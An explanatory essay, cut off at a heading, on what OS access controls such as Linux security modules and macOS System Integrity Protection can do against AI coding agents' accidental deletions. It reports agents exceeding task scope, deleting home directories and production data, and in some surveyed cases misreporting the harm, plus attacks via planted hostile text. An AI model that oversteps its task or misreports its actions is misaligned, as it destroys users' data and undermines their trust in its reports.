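# What operating-system mandatory access controls can and cannot do against AI agents' mistakes

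## How operating systems decide what a program may do

Under mandatory access control (MAC), the operating system enforces a central policy that users and their programs cannot waive. macOS, Linux and Windows all contain controls of this kind, and some of the rules apply even to an administrator's programs. Engineers designed them to stop spies, intruders and malicious software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and ordinary software carries them out, usually on a person's own computer and with that person's rights. Some agents have deleted home directories, software projects and databases by mistake, with no attacker involved. Whether mandatory controls can limit such accidents depends on what the operating system checks when a program tries to delete a file.

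### Processes, users and root

A process is a running program. It cannot access the disk directly, so it must use a system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to perform each operation. The kernel is therefore the one place where a rule can apply to every program on the machine.

On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, every process has a user ID, which identifies the account it runs for. Every file has the user ID of its owner, the ID of a group of accounts, and nine permission bits: three for the owner, three for the group and three for everyone else. According to the Linux manual page that Debian distributes, the first bit in each set of three permits reading, the second writing, and the third executing a file or searching a directory. File listings show these bits as letters, so `rw-r--r--` means that the owner may read and write the file and everyone else may only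 read it. The kernel compares the process's IDs with the file's to decide which set of bits applies.

Deleting a file removes its entry from a directory, so a process needs write and search permission on that directory, regardless of the permission bits on the file itself. Suppose a user, Anna, marks her thesis read-only. A program running under her ID can no longer overwrite the text by accident, but it can still delete the file. The `rm` command often asks for confirmation before it removes a write-protected file, but the kernel does not require this. Anna and any program she runs can also change the file's permission bits.

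The administrator account, root, has user ID 0 and bypasses these permission restrictions. Linux divides root's power into separate units called capabilities, according to Courier's *path_resolution*, a copy of the same manual page. One capability lets a process override the permission bits. People seldom log in as root, but they often run a single command as root by putting `sudo` in front of it.

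When one process starts another, the new process receives a copy of the first one's user ID. Anna's desktop starts under her ID when she logs in, and her browser, editor, terminal and every script she launches inherit it. (Programs such as `sudo`, which exist to change the ID, are the exception.) The permission bits don't distinguish between programs running under the same ID, so if Anna may delete her thesis, her photo manager may too, and so may an agent running as her user.

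### From a model's output to a deleted file

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an executable program with defined arguments, which might write a file, search the web or run a shell command. The language model only produces output, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that output into action. The harness sends the model a list of messages that begins with standing instructions and the user's request. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

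Suppose Anna asks an agent to free some disk space in a software project. The model replies with a call to the shell tool to run `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder `build` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The harness may first request Anna's approval or check the command against a list of forbidden ones. If it goes ahead, it starts a shell, which starts `rm`, and both run under Anna's user ID. `rm` then goes through the folder and makes one system call, `unlinkat`, for each file.

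The Linux kernel's `unlinkat` call takes a reference to a directory, a path name, and a flag for whether the target is a directory. These arguments don't include what Anna typed, why the model chose the command, or how many files `rm` has removed in the past second. Deleting a folder of ten thousand files produces ten thousand requests, and the kernel decides each one separately. The call also doesn't move anything to the desktop's trash folder, which is a feature of file managers.

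Pirch and colleagues compare an agent system to an operating system. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness (their "agent runtime") as the kernel, because it stands between the model and the resources. The analogy is a sensible guide to building a harness. On Anna's laptop, though, the harness is one more process with her user ID, and the real kernel applies the same permission bits to it as to her text editor. Written instructions such as "never delete anything outside the project" are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues describe them as guidance for the model's output that doesn't enforce anything.

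### Discretionary and mandatory control

Permission bits are an example of discretionary access control (DAC). The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), published to rate computers that handled classified information, gives the classic definitions of discretionary and mandatory control. It calls active parties, such as people and processes, subjects, and passive things, such as files and directories, objects. Discretionary control restricts access to objects according to the identity of the subject or its groups. It is discretionary because a subject that holds a permission can pass it on to others, "perhaps indirectly". Mandatory control compares a label for the information's sensitivity with a label for the subject's clearance, and the document requires that nobody can change these labels arbitrarily.

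This definition of mandatory control would leave out most of what the term now covers, because few laptops hold files with clearances attached. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998), in *The Inevitability of Failure*, a paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), argued that it suited neither industry nor the Department of Defense. They called a policy mandatory if a system security policy administrator tightly controls both its logic and the security attributes it uses, and discretionary if ordinary users may help set either. System Integrity Protection on macOS, which stops even root from changing protected system files, meets this wider definition without any notion of secrecy. SELinux and AppArmor, the two best-known mandatory systems on Linux, also meet it.

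A faulty program that Anna starts can reset her permission bits without her knowledge, however carefully she set them, because it acts with her authority. The program cannot change a mandatory rule unless Anna is authorized to change the policy.

### The order of the checks

Both kinds of control determine whether a subject may perform an operation on an object. A 1972 report to the US Air Force by the firm James P. Anderson & Co. gave the name "reference monitor" to an abstract machine that enforces these decisions, and the Department of Defense used the report as a foundation for its criteria. Any real mechanism that implements a reference monitor must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

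When a process asks to delete a file, the kernel treats the process as the subject and the file as the object. It identifies the subject by its user ID and any label that a mandatory access control system has attached to it, and finds the object by following the path name. It then checks whether the policy allows this subject to delete this object, and either deletes it or returns an error code. An agent's shell command prints such an error as "Permission denied" or "Operation not permitted", and the harness returns that message to the model as the command's result.

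Linux has a general framework for adding mandatory policies to its ordinary permissions. It dates from the early 2000s, after the NSA presented SELinux to the kernel's developers and asked them to support mandatory policies in the main kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, agreed this was needed but preferred an interface that several rival systems could use. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting design, which places hooks in the kernel just before the points where it accesses an internal object such as a file. At each hook, the kernel calls a function in the security module, which can allow the operation or force an error.

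These hooks are mainly restrictive. Where the kernel was about to grant access, the module may refuse; where the kernel has already refused, it does not call the module at all. The designers chose this for simplicity, since the kernel abandons many requests early and a power to overrule those refusals would have needed far more hooks. In symbols, for a subject $S$, an operation $op$ and an object $O$:

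$$\text{allowed}(S, op, O) = \text{DAC}(S, op, O) \wedge \text{MAC}(S, op, O)$$

A mandatory policy can therefore take rights away from Anna's programs but cannot give them any that the permission bits deny. Wright and colleagues built in one exception, for root's capabilities, which must be able to override a failed permission check. Root nearly always passes the discretionary (DAC) check, and then only the mandatory (MAC) check can stop a command.

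When a program asks to delete a file, the Linux kernel first finds the path and then runs a hook that lets a security module refuse the request. Next come the ordinary permission check, a second hook that works on the file object itself, and the file system's own routine, which removes the entry. A module that uses the first hook can therefore refuse before the kernel has checked the permission bits, so the usual summary, that ordinary permissions come first and the module second, is not quite accurate for deletion. The order doesn't change the outcome, because the deletion goes through only if every check allows it.

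According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage*, whoever builds the kernel selects its security modules, and a setting at start-up can override the choice. Administrators can no longer load these modules into a running system, as they could in 2002. The capability check always comes first, followed by any number of small modules and then at most one major one, such as SELinux.

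### What the designers feared

The earliest concern was that classified information would leak. In October 1967 a Defense Science Board task force began to study how to protect it on computers that many people shared from remote terminals, and this work eventually led to the 1985 criteria. The mathematics was shaped by the danger of the Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function that exploits the rights of the process that started it. If an officer with a Secret clearance ran such a program, it could copy a Secret file to a place where a spy without clearance could read it. Discretionary permissions cannot prevent this, because the program runs with the officer's rights, which include reading the file.

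The Bell–LaPadula model, from the 1970s, uses two rules to let information flow up to higher security levels but never down. A subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's, meaning its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the object's. A subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses the secrecy rules to protect integrity, the trustworthiness of data. A subject may not read an object of lower integrity or write to one of higher integrity.

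Both models let a program destroy data at its own level. If the subject and object have equal levels, each dominates the other, and all four rules permit the access. An agent running at Anna's level can therefore overwrite any of her files at that level. Bell–LaPadula, applied strictly, even lets a program overwrite a file more secret than itself, because overwriting the file does not reveal its contents. Biba's rules could protect Anna's files only if somebody had given the agent a lower integrity level than hers.

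By 1998, concern had shifted to the internet. Loscocco and colleagues warned that data and code were becoming hard to tell apart, so even a careful person on a single-user machine could pick up malicious code just by viewing a document or web page. They also warned about network services such as firewall proxy servers, which are exposed to the outside world and have flaws. An intruder who takes over a proxy server gains whatever rights it holds, but a mandatory policy can confine the server so that the intruder can reach little else. Many operating systems of the time made such attacks worse by treating programs as either completely privileged or completely unprivileged, so malware that obtained root controlled the whole machine.

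The designers of mandatory access controls considered honest mistakes as well as malice. Loscocco and colleagues wrote that discretionary mechanisms "can not defend against careless or malicious users", and their argument depended little on whether software was flawed or malicious. The 1985 criteria likewise define least privilege, the principle that each subject should hold only the rights its task requires, as a limit on the damage from accident and error as well as from misuse. An agent that misreads a path is flawed software in this sense, so it is reasonable to use a mandatory policy to contain it.

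A mandatory access control policy confines each program to a security domain, the set of objects that it can reach. The program may still misbehave, but the damage stays inside that domain, so the protection depends on how someone defines the domain. Loscocco and colleagues considered personal computers, where the user is often also the administrator. The simplest policy separates only those two roles, which protects the system from the user's programs but leaves the user's documents exposed to them. The researchers suggested dividing the ordinary user role further by function, so that a faulty program could harm only the files that belong to its own kind of work.

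That division is fairly easy to draw for a web server, because the server doesn't need to change the kernel or the password file, and a rule against doing so doesn't interfere with its work. It is harder to draw for Anna's thesis, photographs and source code, because her programs are meant to be able to change them. An agent that she asks to reorganise a project has to rename, overwrite and delete files there. A deletion she wants and one she will regret can reach the kernel as the same system call, from the same process, under the same user ID, and a rule that checks only these things cannot allow one and refuse the other.

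## What agents damage by mistake, and where the damage falls

A mandatory rule protects the files its writers chose, so how well it prevents accidents depends on which files agents destroy. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts.) They call their work the first systematic study of the problem and use it to argue for YoloFS, a filesystem they designed.

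### A survey of 290 reports

The reports include 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 product forum posts, 18 blog posts and 11 entries from the US National Vulnerability Database. They cover thirteen harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61), the code editor Cursor (37), Google's Gemini (32) and GitHub's Copilot (28). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

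The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, which caused confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. To label impact and cause, they first worked through 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers used its labels to check their own for the first 100 and as a draft for the rest. They reviewed its output by hand and revised the definitions as they went.

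The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table excludes reports in which the answer was unknown, so the number of reports varies by row.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project directory? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13% |
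| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | No in 40% (total loss 23%, partial loss 17%), easily 31%, with substantial effort 29% |

The project directory is the folder where the user asks the agent to work, so the agent must be able to change it. In 58% of the reports, the harm was limited to that directory. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes or wrote generated data over real content. A rule that guards the operating system's own files could apply to at most 15% of the cases. The true share may be smaller, because some files that people consider part of the system, such as developer tools, may lie outside the area the operating system protects.

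Whether users got their files back depended largely on what copies existed. Many developers use Git, a program that saves a version of a project each time someone commits changes. Users could often restore a committed file with one command. Uncommitted work had no such copy, and neither did personal files the owner had never backed up.

### What the figures cannot show

These percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage, because millions of people use coding agents and nobody knows how many sessions or commands the 290 reports came from. Anna therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely an agent is to delete her thesis. She can't use it to rank the products either, since a popular tool with a public bug tracker will collect more complaints than an obscure one without.

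The reports also come mostly from cases where protection failed. When the kernel refuses a deletion, the agent receives an error message and the user usually has nothing to complain about. The survey includes one near miss, in which a user asked Copilot to move a file, it proposed deleting the whole folder, and the approval prompt prevented the deletion. But few people report accidents that didn't happen, so the 15% share for system files may be low partly because operating systems already refuse most attempts to damage them.

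The impact figures include both mistakes and attacks. About a quarter of the 207 cases are exploits, and these probably account for many of the leaked secrets. If so, overwriting and deletion make up a larger share of the mistakes than the 83% in the table.

Even a detailed report can leave the cause of data loss unclear. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a contributor reported that everything in a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex desktop app. According to the post, a sandbox limited the agent's writing to one subfolder, and the session log contained no command that moved or deleted anything else in Documents. An outside reader cannot tell whether the log was incomplete or something other than the agent's commands emptied the folder.

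### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have more than one. They identified the harness as a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105.

Wrong actions are the largest group of failures on the model's side, with 130 reports. In 76 of these, the model pursued the wrong goal. For example, a user asked an agent to reorganise folders and archive whatever did not fit a category, and it deleted years of teaching materials. In 50, the model went beyond the scope of the task. One user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Only 27 involve incorrect use of a tool, such as a badly quoted command that wiped a Windows drive.

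Another 56 reports concern instructions that the model did not follow. In 38 of them, the model had the instruction and acted against it. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the model's input, because harnesses condense long conversations to make them fit and can drop rules given at the start of the session. A better model alone would not fix that. The remaining 21 reports on the model's side involve hostile text planted in files or web pages, which is an attack rather than a mistake.

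The harness count of 218 includes the 83 weaknesses, some of which are complaints that a safeguard was too strict, such as a Codex sandbox that blocked people's test programs on macOS. So not all 218 are losses that the harness caused. Still, 147 reports describe guardrails that failed or fitted badly. For example, many harnesses check the text of a shell command against a list of patterns, but the text is a poor guide to what the command will do to the disk. A further 130 reports involve fixed policies that were too loose for some tasks and too tight for others. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

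Users mostly contributed by approving everything in advance, which happened in 80 reports. In one of them, a user chose "allow always" during a routine software installation with Gemini, and the agent then deleted the contents of the home directory. In another 31 reports, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, the effects of running `python3 setup.py` depend entirely on what is in the script, but a request to run it looks routine.

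### From a sound plan to a wrong command

Many of the worst deletions began with a reasonable piece of housekeeping. In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old code repository, and it deleted most of the files on the developer's Mac. Willison (2025) quoted the command that Claude afterwards picked out of the log:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/` are folders inside the repository and made sense as targets, but the last argument did not. Before starting a program, the shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the beginning of a word with the path of the user's home directory. On Anna's Mac, `rm` would receive `/Users/anna/` as one more folder to delete, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. The developer's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, lists what the command covered: the desktop,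 documents and downloads, the keychain that stores passwords, and applications' saved data. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post from Docker, which sells container software, adds that recovery failed because the freed parts of the disk already held only zeros.

The same character caused a different accident in the survey. During a project cleanup, an agent had to remove an item named `~`. It ran the obvious command, `rm -rf ~`, which deleted the home directory. Writing `./~` would have kept the shell from expanding the tilde, because the tilde would no longer be at the beginning of the word.

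A correctly typed command can also do damage if it runs in the wrong directory. A path that does not begin with a slash or a tilde starts from the shell's working directory, and `*` matches nearly everything in that directory. Claude Code once had to empty a build folder, and `rm -rf *` was the right command as long as the shell was in that folder. But the user interrupted the session, the harness lost track of the working directory, and the command ran in the project's top-level directory.

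In another case, a user asked an agent to delete a directory only if it was empty. The agent ran `rm -rf`, which deleted the directory along with files that existed nowhere else. The Unix command `rmdir` would have returned an error instead, because the kernel only lets it remove empty directories. `rm -rf` has no such check, so the files were safe only if the model was right about what the directory contained.

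### The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

The best-documented series of such accidents followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Several Codex users reported that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of a Mac home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (an agent that the main one starts for part of a job) expanded the variable `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped it partway. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a similar case from the developer Joey Kudish. Sol finished the task correctly, then began a cleanup that Kudish hadn't requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting from the home directory. Kudish had backups.

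Within about a week of the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found a common pattern (quoted in Willison, 2026). The user had usually enabled full access mode without a sandbox or auto review, which checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` to set up a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake.

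Every process has a set of environment variables, which are named pieces of text copied from the process that started it. `HOME` contains the path of the user's home directory, and many programs use it to find their settings. Setting `HOME` to a temporary folder is a common way to test a program without touching the real settings. To clean up afterwards, the tester can run `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes the temporary folder only if `HOME` still contains its path.

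Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain how the variable got the wrong value. One likely cause is that an agent changes `HOME` in one shell and the harness runs the next command in a new one. The change isn't copied to the new shell, so the variable again contains `/Users/anna`. The cleanup command's text is the same whether or not the change was lost, so neither Anna nor a filter that examines the text could see the difference. The shell replaces the variable with a path before `rm` starts, so the kernel never receives the variable.

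*GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, describes a pre-release test for destructive mistakes. The test plants a user's changes and data where a model is liable to overwrite them, then measures whether the model can finish its task without doing so. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for the earlier GPT-5.5, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.81 and 0.73. On a stricter measure, which also requires the model to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, hoping to make it more autonomous. The system card also reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were low.

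This evaluation gave some warning, but it tested whether a model overwrote a user's edits, so a model could pass it and still delete the wrong directory during cleanup. Sottiaux maintained that the deletions happened "extremely rarely", in the fuller statement quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. OpenAI gave no count of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

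Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem, and secondary accounts describe the follow-up. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI traced the deletions to temporary cleanup commands that reused system variables such as `$HOME`. It told Codex to avoid reusing these variables, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added safety training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies a deletion command's target before running it. OpenAI also closed off one way users could enter full access mode unintentionally.

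Checking the target should help with this kind of error, as long as the check uses the path that the shell finally passes to `rm`. But all of these changes are in the model or the harness. If they miss a case, the operating system still receives a valid request from a process with the user's rights.

### What ordinary permissions did on their own

An accident in October 2025 shows how far the permission bits alone can limit such a request. The developer Mike Wolak was using Claude Code on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, under WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. According to Docker's account of Wolak's bug report, number 10077 in the Claude Code tracker, the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root directory, the top of the file tree. The log filled with thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, which hold programs, start-up files and system settings. Zhong and colleagues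 report that the command deleted all the user-owned files in the home directory. The log did not capture the command's exact wording.

Root owns those system directories, and their permission bits normally let only root write to them, so the kernel refused each attempt. After each refusal, `rm` printed an error and continued to the next file, because it has no error limit. When `rm` reached the home directory, the deletions succeeded because Wolak's user ID matched the owner of the files.

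Ordinary permissions therefore protected the operating system, which Wolak could have reinstalled, but none of the personal files. That protection needed no mandatory rule, but it depended on the agent running without administrator rights, and agents don't always run that way. In one case from the survey, Gemini issued `sudo rm -rf` against all of Apple's command-line developer tools while trying to fix a missing header file, a small component needed to build programs. Users also run agents on servers, where the work often requires administrator rights. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger blames a Codex agent using the newer GPT-6 Sol for damage to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. A process normally needs root rights to damage systemd.

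### Four standard mistakes

The two differences between these accidents that matter for an operating system are the rights the command ran with and where the data was. Four standard mistakes cover the main combinations and allow macOS, Linux and Windows to be compared on equal terms. The last column of the table gives the baseline, which is what happens when only ordinary permissions apply.

| Mistake | Definition | Result under ordinary permissions alone |
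|---|---|---|
| Home deletion | Recursive deletion of the user's home directory, run with the user's rights | The deletion succeeds, because the user owns the files |
| Whole-disk deletion | Recursive deletion from the top of the file tree, run with administrator rights | The deletion reaches system and personal files alike, because root bypasses the permission bits |
| Project overwrite | Replacing or deleting unsaved or uncommitted work inside the project directory | The change succeeds, because the agent needs write access there to do its job |
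| Remote deletion | Destroying data on another machine with a credential the user holds | The local file permissions do not apply, and the other machine accepts the credential |

The command `rm -rf` performs recursive deletion. The December 2025 case and the GPT-5.6 cases were home-directory deletions. Wolak's accident started like a whole-disk deletion but ran with a user's rights, so it had the effect of a home-directory deletion. In 58% of reports, the harm stayed inside the project, and these were largely project overwrites. Remote deletion barely appears in the survey, which counted misuse of files, but it does happen. The developer Bruno Lemos said that GPT-5.6 Sol had damaged a live production database.

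The next sections discuss home deletion and whole-disk deletion separately for each operating system, because the outcome depends on which paths and programs the system's rules cover. Project overwrite and remote deletion come afterward, because in both cases the agent does the damage with access that its task may legitimately require.

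## System Integrity Protection on macOS

Until September 2015, a process running as root could delete or replace any file in a Mac's operating system. Apple then released OS X 10.11 El Capitan with System Integrity Protection (SIP), which lets only a few of Apple's own programs change the files it protects.

### Why Apple restricted root

Most Macs have one user, who is also the administrator. In *Security and Your Apps*, a talk for software developers, Krstić, Martel and Whalley (2015) pointed out that only a password protects root on these Macs, that it is often weak, and that users will probably give it to a program that asks. According to Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac*, software gained root access when someone entered an administrator's name and password to install it. Before SIP, a printer driver's installer could therefore overwrite any system file or application,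 though it needed to write only a few files of its own. Martel said in the talk that any malware was "one password, or one vulnerability away" from full control.

Malware was the main concern, but Martel also wanted to limit the harm from badly written software. The developer guide that Apple (2015) published with El Capitan describes SIP as a guard against compromise "whether accidental or by malicious code". If an agent runs `rm` on the wrong system folder, that is an accident of this kind.

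### How the kernel recognises a protected file

macOS marks protected items in two ways, as The Eclectic Light Company's *A short trip with rootless* (2018) describes. ("Rootless" was an early name for SIP.) A file called `rootless.conf` lists the main protected folders. Individual items elsewhere carry an extended attribute, a named piece of data attached to a file, called `com.apple.rootless`. When Apple's installer writes system files to the disk, it also sets a flag on them, which the command `ls -lO` displays as the word `restricted`.

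When a process tries to change a restricted file, the kernel checks whether the program has the right entitlement, a named permission in its code signature. The code signature is cryptographic data that identifies who made the program and reveals any later change to it. Unlike permission bits, this check depends on the program rather than the user running it. Only programs that Apple has signed can hold the entitlements for writing to system files, and Apple gives them to very few, such as its installer and software updater. `rm` comes from Apple but has no such entitlement, so it fails on a restricted file even when root runs it.

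`rootless.conf` exempts some folders inside protected ones, including `/System/Library/Caches`, where many programs store temporary data, and `/usr/local`, where people install their own command-line tools. To preserve compatibility, a second list exempts older add-ons such as the Gutenprint printer drivers, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Sierra’s System Integrity Protection (SIP)*. SIP protects the folder that holds both lists, so an agent running as root cannot damage them by mistake.

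The kernel also stops processes from mounting another volume over protected content or writing directly to the disk device that stores it. The second restriction helps prevent accidents with `dd`, a command that copies raw data onto a disk and can destroy everything on it if given the wrong device name. Anna's files usually share a disk with macOS, so the restriction should protect them too if an agent aims `dd` at the startup disk.

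### Running processes and kernel extensions

System Integrity Protection also covers running processes, because a program that could alter Apple's updater in memory could use the updater's entitlement to change protected files. The kernel marks a process as restricted if its program file is protected or has one of Apple's private entitlements. A debugger cannot attach to a restricted process, even when run as root. The system also ignores environment variables that would load extra code into the process, and DTrace, a tool for observing running software, cannot inspect it.

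Kernel extensions run inside the kernel and could disable any check there, so SIP requires developers to sign them with a special certificate from Apple. SIP's limits on kernel extensions and debugging seldom matter when an agent makes a mistake. For example, an agent investigating a crash might try to attach a debugger to the Finder, but it would only get an error.

They did matter to developers. *System Integrity Protection (a.k.a. Rootless)* (Tsai, 2015) collected their complaints at the time. TotalFinder, which added features to the Finder by inserting code into it, could no longer run on a normally configured Mac. The developer Gwynne Raskind argued that an existing flag that makes a file unchangeable would have had the same result. Landon Fuller, another developer, replied that the real difference was who had control, because the Mac's administrator controlled the old flag, whereas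 SIP depends on Apple's signature. In the terms of Loscocco and colleagues (1998), Apple is the policy administrator for this part of Anna's computer, and she is an ordinary user.

### The TrustedBSD framework

According to Apple's *System Integrity Protection*, SIP uses the mandatory access control technology in the macOS kernel. Watson (2013), in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, traces that technology to the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which researchers proposed in 1999 for FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. The framework appeared in FreeBSD in 2003 and had roughly 250 kernel hooks. Like Linux Security Modules, it let different policies plug into the same set of hooks.

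Watson describes how the kernel handles a write to a file. The kernel locks its internal record of the file, then calls `mac_vnode_check_write`, which consults each policy that checks writes. If any policy returns an error, the kernel abandons the write. Otherwise it calls the file system to write the data, then releases the lock. The lock prevents another process from changing the file's security label between the check and the write.

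Developers adapted the framework to OS X between 2003 and 2007, when Apple shipped it in Leopard. Apple had also considered intercepting system calls before they reached the rest of the kernel, but rejected that method because of evidence that it could fail when several operations ran at once. By Snow Leopard, the framework supported three separate policies for restricting risky programs, marking downloaded files, and protecting Time Machine backups. The kernel already had places to put access checks when Apple designed SIP.

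### The signed system volume

macOS now has a second barrier around the same files. In macOS 10.15, Apple moved the operating system to its own volume, a part of the disk that behaves like a separate disk, and made it read-only. macOS 11 added a cryptographic signature, which Apple's *Signed system volume security* describes in detail.

The signature relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different number. macOS arranges the hashes of the system's contents in a tree, in which each parent's hash covers the hashes of its children:

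$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_k)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function SHA-256 and $\|$ joins the numbers end to end. The hash at the top, called the seal, therefore depends on every byte of the system. During installation, the Mac computes the seal and compares it with the value Apple signed.

The Mac then runs from a snapshot, a fixed copy of the volume's state at one moment. Howard Oakley, quoted in *Is Big Sur's System Volume Sealed?* (Tsai, 2020), explains that the installer creates the system on an ordinary volume, and the Mac then mounts the sealed snapshot in its place. Whenever the Mac reads data from the snapshot, it recomputes the hash and withholds the data if the hash is wrong. On Macs with Apple silicon, Apple's own processors, the software that starts the kernel also checks the seal at every start. If that check fails, the Mac stops and prompts the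 user to reinstall macOS.

SIP is an access rule, so it works only while macOS is running and can check each request. It can also protect selected items on a writable volume. The seal covers only the system volume, but it reveals any change, including one caused by a failing disk. Either SIP or the seal is enough to stop an agent from deleting something in the sealed system. The Eclectic Light Company's *Controlling System Integrity Protection using csrutil* (2024) gives a separate command for disabling the seal, so turning off SIP leaves the seal in place.

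### What lies outside the protected area

Everything that changes in daily use is stored on a separate volume, called Data. macOS uses firmlinks to show the two volumes as a single tree of folders, with each linked folder on the Data volume appearing at its usual path. The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS depends on firmlinks* (2023) lists these paths, including `/Users`, `/Applications`, `/Library`, `/opt`, `/private` and `/usr/local`. A path can therefore look like part of the system and still be writable. The Data volume also has a second path inside a protected folder, `/System/Volumes/Data`, but Anna's files are no safer from an agent that uses that path.

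Apple lists protected and writable locations in *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac* and repeats the lists in *Learn how System Integrity Protection protects Mac*. The table compares these lists with what SIP covers in practice.

| Location | What SIP covers there | Apple's current lists |
|---|---|---|
| Home directories, in `/Users` | No personal files | Absent from both lists |
| `/Applications` | Only apps that come with macOS | Writable, except for those apps |
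| `/Library` | A few marked items | Writable |
| `/usr/local` | Nothing | Writable, although the rest of `/usr` is protected |
| `/opt` | Nothing | Absent from both lists |
| `/var` | The link itself and some of the contents | Protected |
| External disks, in `/Volumes` | Nothing | Absent from both lists |

The entry for `/var` is misleading because SIP protects only the link at that path and some of the contents of `/private/var`, the folder it points to. That folder is on the Data volume and holds logs, temporary files and databases that programs have to change.

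Apple's clearest statement about external disks is still from the 2015 talk, in which Martel said SIP applied "for now" only to the startup volume. The Eclectic Light Company reports the same limit in its article on Sierra.

SIP does not protect Apple's command-line developer tools, which normally install in `/Library/Developer`, outside the directories it covers. In a case that Zhong and colleagues recorded, Gemini ran `sudo rm -rf` against these tools.

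SIP affects files in home directories in one unusual way. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of SIP* (2025), macOS attaches an attribute called `com.apple.macl` to many user documents, and SIP prevents programs from removing it. But SIP doesn't stop programs from deleting the documents themselves.

### Whole-disk deletion under SIP

Suppose an agent means to empty a build folder and runs `sudo rm -rf "$BUILD"/*`, but the variable `BUILD` is empty. The path becomes `/*`, which the shell replaces with the names of nearly everything at the top of the file tree. Because `rm` runs as root, it passes the ordinary permission checks.

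Every deletion fails in `/bin`, `/sbin` and most of `/usr` and `/System`. SIP blocks them because the files are restricted and `rm` lacks the entitlement, and the snapshot is read-only anyway. The agent sees "Operation not permitted" or "Read-only file system", depending on which check comes first, and `rm` continues to the next file.

`rm` deletes the programs Anna installed in `/Applications`, most of `/Library`, and the tools in `/usr/local` and `/opt`. It also deletes the files of every account on the Mac, which are in `/Users`. If a backup disk or shared network folder is connected, it appears in `/Volumes`, and `rm` tries to delete its contents too. SIP allows all these deletions, although macOS has separate privacy permissions, known as TCC, that may block access to some personal files.

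The sealed system survives, so the kernel should still start. Anna may not get a usable desktop, though, because macOS keeps its account records and many settings on the Data volume. Apple's documents do not describe this accident, but the Mac would probably either run its first-time setup again or fail before the login window appears. Anna could then reinstall macOS from the recovery system, which Apple stores separately. Reinstalling replaces the system and keeps the existing applications and data, so it would repair the Mac but would not restore the deleted documents.

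### Home deletion under SIP

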